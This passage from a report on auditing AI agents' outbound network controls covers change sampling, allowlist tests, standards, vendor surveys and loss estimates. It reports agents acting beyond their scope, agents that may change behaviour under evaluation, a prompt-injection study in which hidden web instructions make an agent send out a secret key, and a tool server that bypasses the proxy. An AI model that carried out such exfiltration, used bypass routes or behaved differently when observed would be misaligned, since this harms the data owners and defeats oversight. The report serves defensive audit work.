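The invoice agent's policy went through six versions in the period, from 9 to 14, so the auditor checks them all. For each one, the auditor compares the approval and installation dates, the approved and installed texts, and the names of the people who requested, approved and installed it. Version 13 corrected a misspelt host name, and the same engineer requested and approved it. The change did no harm, but if the repository lets anyone approve their own request, the control has a design fault as well as one lapse in operation.

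A large company may make too many changes to check by hand, so auditors often check a sample of about 25. But if 5% of changes had no approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time (0.95 to the power of 25). A sample of 60 would miss them about 5% of the time. Where the rules are code in a repository, a program can match every change to its approval, and the auditor can spend the time checking whether the approvals made sense.

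Version 11 was an urgent exception. Staff gave the agent access to a currency service on the evening of Friday 4 September, with a full review due on Monday. Nobody did the review, and the rule should have lapsed on Monday night. Version 12 removed it on 28 September, three weeks late. The proxy's log shows 63 requests to the service after the deadline, all for exchange rates, so the company probably lost nothing.

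The auditor's evidence is the exception form, the two policy versions and the log of requests made after expiry. Finding out why the automatic removal failed is more important. If the same program was supposed to remove every expired exception, the auditor should look for others it missed.

### Recertification

Recertifying an agent's permissions every six months is reasonable if the agent handles confidential data, and once a year may be enough for other agents. A change of owner should prompt an extra review, as a new tool or a more capable model does.

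An owner can decide almost nothing from a form that shows only a host name and a tick box. The form should also show the purpose on record, who approved the permission, when the agent last used it and how much data it sent. The invoice agent's owner can then see that the vendor host receives about 2,000 requests a day, and can ask why it receives so many if the number of invoices has halved.

The auditor checks that the right person signed the form on time, and that any permission the owner withdrew is gone from the live policy. The auditor also checks how long the review took. If the owner of 12 agents confirmed 180 permissions in four minutes, that is little more than a second for each. The owner may have studied the list beforehand, so the auditor should pick a few permissions and ask what they are for. If the owner doesn't know, the auditor records a finding, even if the permission was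 there before that owner took over.

Some companies might prefer to remove any permission that an agent hasn't used for 90 days. This is more reliable than a manager's memory, but it will occasionally break a task that runs once a year. Asking the owner first, and removing the permission if they don't reply, seems a fair compromise.

### Comparing the live policy with the approved one

The auditor exports the policy that the proxy is applying and compares it with version 14, which the head of finance approved on 12 November. Both allow the same two hosts, deny the rest and use enforced mode. The auditor also confirms that the policy is attached to the agent, and that the firewall still drops traffic that bypasses the proxy.

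That covers only the day of the comparison. Each record in the proxy's log includes the policy's mode, and the records for 17 to 19 November show it was observe-only. An engineer had relaxed the policy to find out why a payment lookup was failing, then restored it. In those two days, three requests went to hosts that weren't on the list.

The control was well designed and working when the auditor arrived, but it had not worked throughout the period. The change also did not appear in any of the six policy versions, because the mode was a separate switch outside the policy file. The company should put the switch under the same approval process as the list, and somebody has to find out what the three requests contained.

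### One permitted request and one forbidden request

The last step is to repeat the test that the administrator ran when the policy went live, sending one permitted request and one forbidden one. Imam points out that when a company has only checks inside the application, the main signal it has is a successful reply from a tool.

For the forbidden request, the auditor puts a harmless page on a company-controlled host that isn't on the agent's list. An ordinary machine should be able to open the page, since otherwise a broken server would look like a successful block. The auditor then runs a short script inside the invoice agent's environment, using the agent's own login to the proxy. The script requests a dummy payment record from the finance host, then the test page.

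| Permitted request | Forbidden request | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails, and the proxy logs a denial | The rule works on this route at this moment |
| Succeeds | Arrives at the test host | Nothing enforces the rule on this route |
| Succeeds | Fails, with no entry in the log | Something else stopped it, or the logging is broken |
| Fails | Fails | A general fault, which proves nothing about the rule |

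A script is better than asking the agent to open the page, because if the model declines, the auditor hasn't tested the network. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Asking the agent is a useful extra test of the whole system, but the auditor shouldn't count a refusal as a network block.

The auditor repeats the forbidden request through each tool. The proxy blocks the script and the agent's web-fetching tool. But the payment tool server has a function that opens any web address, and when the auditor uses it, the request reaches the test host because the server runs on another machine and has no outbound rule of its own. Although every document about the agent's policy was in order, this is the most serious fault in the agent's approved set-up.

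The evidence is the script, both replies, the proxy's log and the test host's log, all with matching times. After the company fixes the tool server, the auditor should send the same request again before closing the finding.

### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the most comprehensive official guidance on governing agents. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

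The guidance creates no legal duty or penalty, and nobody can certify a company against it. A regulator or an insurer might still ask why a company ignored it, so auditors have good reason to use it as a checklist.

The most restrictive recommendation in the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give agents broad or unrestricted access. An agent that reads payment records arguably exceeds that limit. Many companies will decide to exceed it, and an auditor can reasonably ask who made that decision and where they recorded the reasons.

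The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, tied to an authorised role in the trusted registry. They also recommend a registry of third-party components and an approved list of tools and tool versions. They don't specify how often to compare the agent registry with the agents actually running, or which records to use, so matching the registry against bills and network logs is an auditor's way of carrying out the advice.

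The agencies give less detail on risk ownership. They say organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and assign responsibility for errors, but they let each organisation choose the owner.

The agencies argue for **segmentation** using a hypothetical customer-support agent. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without checking its privileges, and an attacker takes it over. The agent checked its permissions only at start-up, so it keeps relying on that outdated result. Because the agent is poorly separated from the others, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend placing high-risk agents in separate domains, with strict controls on what one agent hands to another. An auditor can test the separation by sending one more forbidden request, from one agent's environment to another's.

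The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and regularly auditing changes to identities and privileges. They also recommend that people review the logs alongside automated analysis. The agencies call for regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including barriers to communication. This is the closest they come to recommending a test in which the agent attempts a forbidden request.

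The agencies list network egress among the actions that need **human approval**. Most companies will need their auditor to accept one approval for each destination, which is a generous interpretation of the advice.

The guidance lists dozens of practices without ranking them or setting thresholds, so two auditors could apply it to the same company and reach different conclusions. The agencies also concede that methods for evaluating agents are immature and may miss critical problems. They advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, so most of the firm requirements come from documents written for other kinds of software.

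### Standards with outbound rules

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies choose to. Its control on boundary protection, SC-7, requires an organisation to monitor and control communications at the edges of its systems. An enhancement, SC-7(5), requires default deny for outbound as well as inbound traffic, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-7(5) Deny By Default*, a copy of the catalogue entry. SC-7(5) is in the standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

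AC-4, on information flow, applies more directly to the problem of payroll data going to an approved vendor. It requires the system to enforce approved rules about which information may move within it and between connected systems. The AU controls cover which events to log, what each record contains, who reviews the records, how to protect them and how long to keep them. The organisation sets the retention period itself.

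According to its list of changes, the August 2025 release of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) did not change the wording of SC-7 or AC-4. In AU-2 and AU-3, it changed only the references to related controls.

Auditors often use SC-7(4) for exceptions. As quoted in SPARTA's *SC-7(4)*, part of a guide to securing spacecraft, it requires an organisation to document the need for each exception and its duration, review exceptions at set intervals, and remove those no longer needed. These requirements would have covered the currency service, although SC-7(4) strictly applies to external telecommunications services, so using it for an agent's temporary host goes slightly beyond its scope.

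SC-7(10) covers preventing exfiltration and calls for regular exfiltration tests. It is the enhancement closest to having an auditor attempt a forbidden request, but NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard sets of controls, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

Some US suppliers face similar rules. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified federal information usually have to meet NIST's SP 800-171, and STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* reproduces its requirement to deny inbound and outbound traffic by default. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection* applies SC-7 to cloud companies that sell to the US government. Its added guidance mainly concerns traffic from public-facing components into internal networks, so it is less useful for controlling an agent that might leak data.

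NIST is also working on overlays, which adapt the catalogue to one kind of system. The plan in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* included overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists the agent overlays as proposed, so auditors have no NIST overlay for agents to test against. The only outline it offers is for predictive AI.

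PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is more specific. It binds companies that store, process or transmit card data, through their contracts with banks and card networks. Version 4.0.1 requires them to allow only necessary outbound traffic from the systems that hold card data and to deny the rest. They must review their network rules at least every six months and keep stored settings consistent with the active ones. None of this applies to the invoice agent if it has no access to card data or the systems connected to that data.

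In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its system and its own controls, and an accountant judges whether they meet general criteria, one of which covers restricting the transmission and removal of information. SOC 2 does not prescribe firewall rules, so the accountant will normally test an allowlist for agents only if the company has named it as a control.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against. It covers roles, risk assessment, internal audits and suppliers, and it calls for event logs at least while an AI system is in use. It doesn't require default deny or any other limit on network destinations. A company could be certified while its agents had open internet access, provided it had assessed and accepted the risk.

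### DORA and financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the European Union. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (PwC Legal, *EU RegCORE Client Alert*, 2026). Technical standards that the EU adopted under the act set out the details.

A firm must document all its network connections and data flows, and set out who specifies, approves, changes and reviews its firewall rules. For systems that support critical or important functions, it must check those rules and update access rights at least every six months. For other systems, it must update access rights at least once a year. The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. After an emergency change, the firm must reassess and approve the change.

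If the invoice agent belonged to a bank, several of the findings could be breaches of law. The engineer who approved version 13 wasn't independent, and nobody reassessed the currency service. The bank would also find it hard to defend letting two agents share one finance login, because firms must be able to identify the people and systems that access their information.

The European Union also requires firms to log network traffic, protect the logs from tampering, synchronise their systems' clocks and detect failures in logging. Each firm sets its own retention period, based on the purpose of the logs and its assessment of the risk.

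On 31 July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, published a statement on advanced AI, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*. The statement is mostly about attackers who use AI, but an annex that expressly adds no requirements includes suggestions relevant to audits. The annex recommends continuously updated inventories that include AI components, and warns that annual penetration tests or compliance audits may no longer be enough. It suggests that firms check more often and move towards continuous monitoring where possible.

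The audit steps correspond fairly closely to the detailed texts.

| Audit step | NIST SP 800-53 | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | DORA technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the inventory | Keep an inventory of system components (CM-8) | Keep an inventory of systems in scope | Document all connections and data flows |
| Sample rule changes | Review and approve changes (CM-3) | Approve changes to network controls | Keep approvers independent |
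| Check exceptions and recertifications | Remove exceptions without a current need (SC-7(4)) | Review network rules every six months | Check rules every six months for critical functions |
| Compare live and approved policies | Set and monitor configurations (CM-6) | Keep stored and active settings consistent | Keep a secure baseline for network components |
| Send test requests | Deny by default (SC-7(5)), with optional exfiltration tests (SC-7(10)) | Test the separation of card systems every year | Prevent and detect data leaks |
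| Use the logs | Record, review, protect and retain (AU controls) | Keep logs for 12 months | Log network traffic and detect logging failures |

### What auditors infer about agents

The requirements in the table don't mention AI agents. Auditors apply them to agents by reasoning that an agent is a program whose requests cross the system's boundary, so a rule for all traffic at the boundary must cover those requests. This reasoning is hard to dispute for network rules.

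Other inferences are weaker. NIST requires a log record to identify the people or entities associated with an event. An auditor may conclude that a record of an agent's request must identify both the agent and the employee it was working for, but a company could argue that the agent's login is enough. A periodic review of "accounts" may or may not include each host on an agent's allowlist. DORA's duty to document all connections is hard to apply to a research agent that visits hundreds of new sites a week. Recording the category of site and the proxy used seems a sensible way to meet this duty, though a supervisor might want more.

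The company and the auditor should settle such points in writing before the audit period begins. Otherwise they will argue about them after a finding, when the company benefits from the narrower reading.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs only from AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify, but one that matches invoices to orders is very unlikely to.

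The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the old deadline.

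The rules cover a high-risk system in use before its compliance date only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, depending largely on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant design change.

Under the AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. The act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention network destinations, though an auditor can reasonably infer that a recruitment agent's log should include them.

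Both the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Omnibus did not change this wording for deployers, as the earlier version in the European Commission's *Article 26* shows. The duty covers only logs under the organisation's control. A customer whose supplier hosts the agent and keeps the logs may have little to retain, and should secure access to the logs in the contract. Osborne Clarke also gives a ten-year period for the provider's technical and quality documents, but it does not apply to logs.

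| Text | Who has to comply | Minimum retention of logs | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| DORA technical standards | EU financial firms | The firm decides | 17 January 2025 |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Companies that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three readily available | Already in force |
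| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies, and others by choice or contract | The organisation decides | Already in force |
| SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose them or whose customers insist | None fixed | When the company adopts them |

The act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use by exploiting vulnerabilities. It doesn't prescribe an allowlist, but an auditor could argue that the requirement covers prompt injection and that limiting the destinations a system can connect to is a proportionate defence.

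### Whether a certificate shows containment

Security engineers sometimes dismiss certificates as paperwork, and the incidents of 2026 strongly support that view. An auditor who read the prompts for Anthropic's hacking exercises and interviewed both Anthropic and Irregular would have received consistent, sincere and wrong answers about internet access. The auditor could have found the mistake in seconds by sending one request to an outside host.

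Another weakness is that a company chooses which systems its SOC 2 report or ISO certificate covers. It may include the product it sells but leave out the agents its own staff use. A supplier's report also normally lists controls that the customer has to operate, so a clean report is still accurate if a customer leaves its cloud agents on "Allow all network access".

The usual response is to test continuously. The hourly forbidden request that checks the logging can also test the rule, and it would have made 4,392 attempts during the six months of the audit. It would have raised an alarm within an hour of the engineer's change on 17 November, long before the auditor read the logs. Hourly testing fits the ESAs' advice to move from annual checks towards continuous ones, and it costs very little. The program should change its test host from time to time, so that nobody can pass the test by blocking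 one address, and it should send requests through every tool the agent has.

Continuous testing can show that a system obeys a rule, but not whether the rule is a good one. In the AISI case, requests to outside hosts would have succeeded as intended, because the institute had permitted them. The invoice agent could likewise pass 4,392 tests while sending payroll data to its approved vendor. To catch a bad rule, a person has to review whether the permission still makes sense, and the evidence of that review is a written record.

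A certificate alone is therefore weak evidence that agents are contained, though it shows that an outsider has looked at how the company makes decisions. A customer choosing a hosted agent should ask the supplier whether the report covers the agent platform, and when the supplier last tested each of the agent's tools with a forbidden request. A supplier that tests continuously can answer the second question with a log extract from that morning.

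## How well organisations govern agent access, and how to measure the remaining risk

An audit can establish how well one company controls its agents. The main evidence about companies in general is a set of surveys from 2026, and security firms with products to sell paid for most of them. The surveys generally found that many organisations can't fully see or stop what their agents do. Their estimates of how often agents cause trouble vary widely, and they contain very little about outbound access.

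### What the surveys asked

In a survey by Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections inside company networks, 49% of respondents said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran another survey for Cequence, which sells security for APIs and agents. Only 32.7% of those respondents gave agents least privilege, meaning no more access than the work requires (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*).

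The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) announced the results of a survey conducted for Zenity, another agent security company. The network security company Netskope supported Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026). The table also includes the Trellix survey of CISOs, which Pogorelec describes.

| Source | Sponsor | Respondents | Date | Question | Answer |
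|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorz | Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | Reported October 2026 | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% yes |
| Mascellino | Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Reported September 2026 | Do you give agents least privilege? | 32.7% yes |
| Mascellino | Cequence | The same 202 | Reported September 2026 | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope? | 65% yes |
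| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | How often do agents exceed their intended permissions? | 53% "occasionally or sometimes", 8% never |
| Pogorelec | Trellix | 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees | Reported October 2026 | Was an AI agent or other autonomous system linked to an insider incident in the past year? | 95% yes |
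| Cybersecurity Insiders | Netskope | 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals | Early 2026 | "In the past year, has an AI tool caused an operational issue?" | 37% yes |

The Cybersecurity Insiders question is word for word. The others follow published summaries, so the original wording may differ.

### Why the numbers differ

Small changes in a survey question can change the result substantially, which lets writers choose the figure that suits their argument. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but the figure fell to 49% when the question was about auditing every action.

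The surveys also differ widely in what they count as a problem. EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable impact on the organisation and 36% who caught a near miss, according to TechInformed. Trellix's 95% covers any link between an AI system and an insider incident, however minor. Illumio's 76% includes every "issue or warning sign". The most common was a bad recommendation that would have created a risk if followed, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 29% described the problem as a minor nuisance and 8% as a significant disruption. Only EMA and Cybersecurity Insiders separate out the more serious cases, and their figures for these, 29% and 8%, are far below the headline figures.

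Some of the organisations had few agents that could cause incidents. Among the Cybersecurity Insiders respondents, 33% had agents in limited or full production, 34% were only experimenting, 10% prohibited agents and 23% reported unapproved use. According to AAP, a study by Economist Enterprise, supported by the data security company Rubrik, covered 804 executives who all had agents running. A higher incident rate in the second group wouldn't mean that its members governed their agents worse.

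A bigger difficulty is that respondents can report only what they noticed. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days, yet only 1% were unsure whether an agent had acted out of scope. Some of the third who reported no out-of-scope actions probably had no way of knowing. A company that improves its logging may well report more incidents the following year.

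Sampling error matters less than any of this. With a truly random sample, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 202 respondents and 2.8 with 1,253. Cybersecurity Insiders quotes the second figure, but it doesn't account for who agreed to answer or how they understood the question.

### What the sponsors gain

Most sponsors benefit from alarming results, and their surveys tend to find a shortage of whatever they sell. Illumio's survey found too little emphasis on restricting access, and Netskope's found a lack of controls that inspect traffic in transit. Zenity's website openly recommends the survey report it sponsored to security leaders who need to "make the case internally for dedicated AI agent security investment", and offers them a product demonstration on the same page. Zenity also helped write the questionnaire, although the Cloud Security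 Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

The survey answers may be accurate, but exaggeration is easier to find in the summaries. A key finding in the Cybersecurity Insiders report is that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. A chart later in the report shows that only 35% fit that description, because they would see the action afterwards in the logs. The 91% also includes 32% who have no visibility into agents' actions and 24% who can prevent some actions.

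The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents answered "occasionally or sometimes" when asked about scope violations. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, said that these violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who didn't answer "never", which overstates how many organisations have routine violations.

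### Breach costs in two very different samples

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises the company's latest yearly study, which the Ponemon Institute conducted. All 602 organisations in the study had a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't show how common breaches are. The "one in four" refers to malicious breaches in which attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, not to breaches involving companies' own agents.

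More than 20% of the organisations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), which supports the emphasis on tool servers and settings over the model itself. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 92% of the organisations whose AI models were attacked had failed to control access to them properly. This is weaker evidence for access controls than it appears, because only about four in ten organisations said they limited access to their AI systems at all.

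IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Joos (2026) gives $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for other incidents. IBM, which sells security software, also reports that companies using AI and automation in their security work saved almost $2 million per breach.

The UK government's figures look very different. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses a representative sample, and neither department has a product to sell. It found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. The median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000 overall and £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

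Both sets of figures can be right, because most of the UK cases were phishing, much of which did no damage, while IBM studied organisations whose data had been breached. Averages also depend heavily on a few very large losses, which the UK statisticians acknowledge their survey can't measure well. In the UK survey's only figure on AI governance, 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices in place to manage its cyber risks. This lends some independent support to the vendors' general picture, though many of those businesses probably don't run agents.

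### What the surveys say about outbound rules

Hardly any of the questions concern outbound connections. The most direct one is in Cequence's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*, which found that 14% of organisations let agents connect to outside tools and data over MCP without restriction. A majority limit those connections to an approved list, but only 49% of that group have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list. At most, about 42% of the whole sample have such a team (49% of the remaining 86%).

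Cybersecurity Insiders found that only 8% of organisations had policies governing MCP. This is hard to reconcile with EMA's higher figure, even allowing for the months between the two results. Many organisations in the Cybersecurity Insiders sample had banned agents or were only testing them, so they had less reason to write such a policy. Some respondents may also have taken "policy" to mean a formal document, whereas EMA would have counted an approved list in a settings page.

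Neither question covers what an agent's browser or scripts can reach, or whether the company enforces default deny. Other answers come close without settling the matter:

- In Illumio's survey, 26% said an agent or AI tool had connected to systems without security approval, and 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls.
- Cybersecurity Insiders found that 23% mainly enforce AI policies by blocking traffic at a gateway or proxy, while 31% rely on written rules and staff compliance. These answers cover employees' use of chatbots as well as agents.
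- In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which The Paypers reports, 11% automatically block an agent's action when it exceeds its scope. A further 24% require a log entry and 38% require human approval.

The share of organisations that enforce a list of destinations for their agents is therefore unknown. Automatic prevention is probably a minority practice. EMA found that 34% of organisations check an agent's authority when it acts, and the figures from surveys with other sponsors and questions are lower. Roughly half of large organisations also seem to lack the records needed for such a check, as 47% of EMA's respondents had no reliable agent inventory.

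### Whether outbound rules reduce harm

No published field study appears to have compared the harm to organisations that enforce outbound rules for agents with the harm to those that don't. The evidence consists of laboratory tests and one much-quoted correlation.

The correlation comes from a survey by Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls. Among 205 security and infrastructure leaders, those with over-privileged AI systems reported a 76% incident rate, against 17% for those who limited AI to the access each task needed. The gap is large, but it concerns privileges in general, and the respondents assessed their own access controls and incidents. A security leader who has recently dealt with an incident is more likely to conclude that the agent had too much access. Companies with tight permissions may also have fewer incidents because they run fewer agents.

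Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested outbound rules in *Silent Egress* (2026). They asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to send a secret key to an outside site. Without defences, the agent leaked the key in all 30 runs. A firm instruction to ignore commands in web content reduced this to 20 runs. With a domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send the key in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt.

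The allowlist result was almost certain in advance because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. The written instruction did badly by comparison, which is the more useful finding. In the wider experiment of 480 runs, the agent's visible reply looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so a user reading the replies would have noticed very little. The researchers used one small model and did not measure how much legitimate work the list would block. They also acknowledge that an attacker could send data through a compromised site on the list.

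In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested that weakness with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm from attacks, but it also blocked the uploads. Adding a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests on the agent's behalf restored the uploads, but secrets went out with them to the approved service. The paper concludes that authorising a destination does not authorise the data sent to it.

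A rule also has to apply to the route that traffic takes. *COHORT* (2026) describes tests of defences on emulated networks, in which filtering at the network's edge succeeded in only 5.8% of 139 cases, while hardening individual machines succeeded in 63.3% of 341. The filtering rules looked correct but often didn't match the path of the traffic. They targeted connections such as malware contacting its operator, not AI agents, so the percentage doesn't apply to agents. But rules for agents can have the same flaw, and an auditor can easily find it by making a request that the rules forbid and checking whether it is blocked.

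Together, these tests are good evidence that an enforced list stops requests to unlisted hosts. The amount of harm this prevents in a working company depends on how many leaks would otherwise have gone to an unlisted host, and nobody has measured that.

### Measures a company can compute

A company can assess its own agents without a survey by calculating six measures from the inventory, the policy files and the proxy's log.

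| Measure | How to compute it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents under enforced rules | Agents whose every outbound route has a rule in enforced mode, divided by all agents running | Leaves out agents nobody has found |
| Unknown destinations per week | Hosts that agents tried to reach for the first time and that no approved list contains | Falls if logging breaks, and rises with every browsing agent |
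| Permitted destinations never used | Permitted pairs of agent and host with no request in 90 days, divided by all permitted pairs | Includes hosts needed once a year |
| Expired exceptions | Exceptions still in the live policy after their end date, with the number of days overdue | Misses exceptions that never had an end date |
| Time to detect | From the first forbidden action to the moment a person learns of it | Covers only the cases somebody detected |
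| Time to revoke | From the decision to cut off access to the agent's last successful request | Looks better in a planned rehearsal than at night |

An agent doesn't count as covered in the first measure if its tool server is unrestricted, even if its proxy rule is enforced. Otherwise the audited invoice agent would have counted as covered, although its payment tool could open any address.

Organisations need to report both times as a median and a maximum, because an average can hide one very bad case. Surveys give a rough idea of how quickly companies believe they can detect and respond to incidents. CISOs in the Trellix survey estimated about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer. EMA found that 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes,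 while 54.5% needed hours.

The organisations in the 2026 incidents took between three days and about seven months to detect them, even though they had far better records than most. Survey respondents may detect incidents faster, but they are more likely to be describing the ones that were easy to spot. If a company finds a seven-month-old problem during an audit, its time to detect should rise sharply that quarter, and managers shouldn't punish anyone for the increase.

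### How many agents are there?

Suppose a company has 140 agents in its inventory, enforces rules on 98 of them, and reports 70% coverage. A search of network logs and bills then finds 60 more agents, none of them under enforced rules. Coverage is now 98 out of 200, or 49%. The company's security has not changed, but the first figure was 21 percentage points too high.

The 70% figure shows how much work remains on the agents the company knows about, but not how much of its agent traffic is under control. A board that sees "70% of agents" will take it to mean 70% of all agents. A manager with a coverage target also has a reason not to look for more agents, since each discovery lowers the score. The company can avoid these problems by reporting both figures and treating newly discovered agents as a success for the team that found them.

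An organisation can estimate how many agents it has missed with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose 150 agents appear in the network logs, 120 appear in the bills, and 90 appear in both. The bills therefore include 60% of the agents in the logs (90 of 150). If they include the same share of all agents, the total is 120 divided by 0.6, or 200. The two sources together contain 180 different agents, so about 20 remain unseen, though even 200 may be an undercount.

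The method assumes that an agent found in one source is no more likely to appear in the other. In practice it often is, because approved agents tend to have both a company bill and a company network connection. This makes the overlap too large, which pushes the estimate too low.

The coverage figure also counts every agent equally, whatever its risk. The company is safer if its 102 uncovered agents only read public websites than if one of them handles payroll. Reporting coverage separately for agents with access to confidential data solves most of this problem.

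### An expected-loss calculation

A company can combine coverage with two other estimates to get an expected yearly loss:

Expected loss = attempts per year × chance that nothing stops an attempt × average loss when one succeeds

In this hypothetical example, a company's 200 agents make a total of four attempts a year to send confidential data somewhere it shouldn't go, and each agent is equally likely to make one. Enforced rules stop 90% of attempts by the 98 agents they cover, and nothing stops attempts by the other 102. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.49 × 0.10 + 0.51 × 1, or 55.9%. If the average loss per successful attempt is $200,000, the expected loss is 4 × 0.559 × $200,000, or $447,200 a year.

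| Scenario | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 55.9% | $200,000 | $447,200 |
| Company wrongly assumes 70% coverage | 4 | 37.0% | $200,000 | $296,000 |
| Rules stop only half the attempts they cover | 4 | 75.5% | $200,000 | $604,000 |
| Rules cover 190 of the 200 agents | 4 | 14.5% | $200,000 | $116,000 |
| One attempt every two years | 0.5 | 55.9% | $200,000 | $55,900 |
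| Twenty attempts a year | 20 | 55.9% | $200,000 | $2,236,000 |
| Small average loss | 4 | 55.9% | $10,000 | $22,360 |
| Average loss near IBM's figure | 4 | 55.9% | $5 million | $11,180,000 |

The expected loss is $2,795 if the rare attempts and small losses occur together, and $55.9 million with 20 attempts and IBM's figure. A board could justify almost any budget by choosing a number from that range.

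The number of attempts is poorly known because the surveys count organisations that had at least one incident, not incidents per agent. A company's own log of denied requests is a better source, but many denials come from bad links. The 90% is also a guess, because the laboratory result of 30 out of 30 applies to hosts that aren't on the list, and a leak through an approved supplier would get past the rule every time.

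The average loss may be the least reliable of the three. If 99 incidents out of 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $19 million, the average is about $200,000. But a company with 20 past incidents has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of having had only $10,000 incidents, in which case the average in its records would be $10,000.

The calculation is more useful for comparing options than for predicting a loss. Extending the rules from 98 agents to 190 cuts the expected loss by 74%, whatever the number of attempts and the size of the loss, because those two inputs cancel out. The percentage does depend on the 90% figure and on the assumption that all agents are equally likely to cause trouble. The dollar saving, $331,200 a year in the starting case, also depends on the number of attempts and the size of the loss.

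### What restriction costs

Strict rules also stop legitimate work, and Singh and Srinivasa are among the few who have measured how much. With their restrictive sandbox, the coding agent completed 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. Losing a quarter to half of the useful work would lead most managers to switch the rules off. An ordinary company with a sensible allowlist should lose much less, though, because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and some of them needed the network access that the sandbox removed.

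The survey evidence on how much security concerns hold back agent projects is vaguer. 24x7 Magazine reports that 98% of respondents to a survey by Apono, which sells access management, said security and data concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. A single extra form could count as an added review step. In EMA's survey, about 30% of agent pilots had stopped, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those, though some of them probably should have been stopped.

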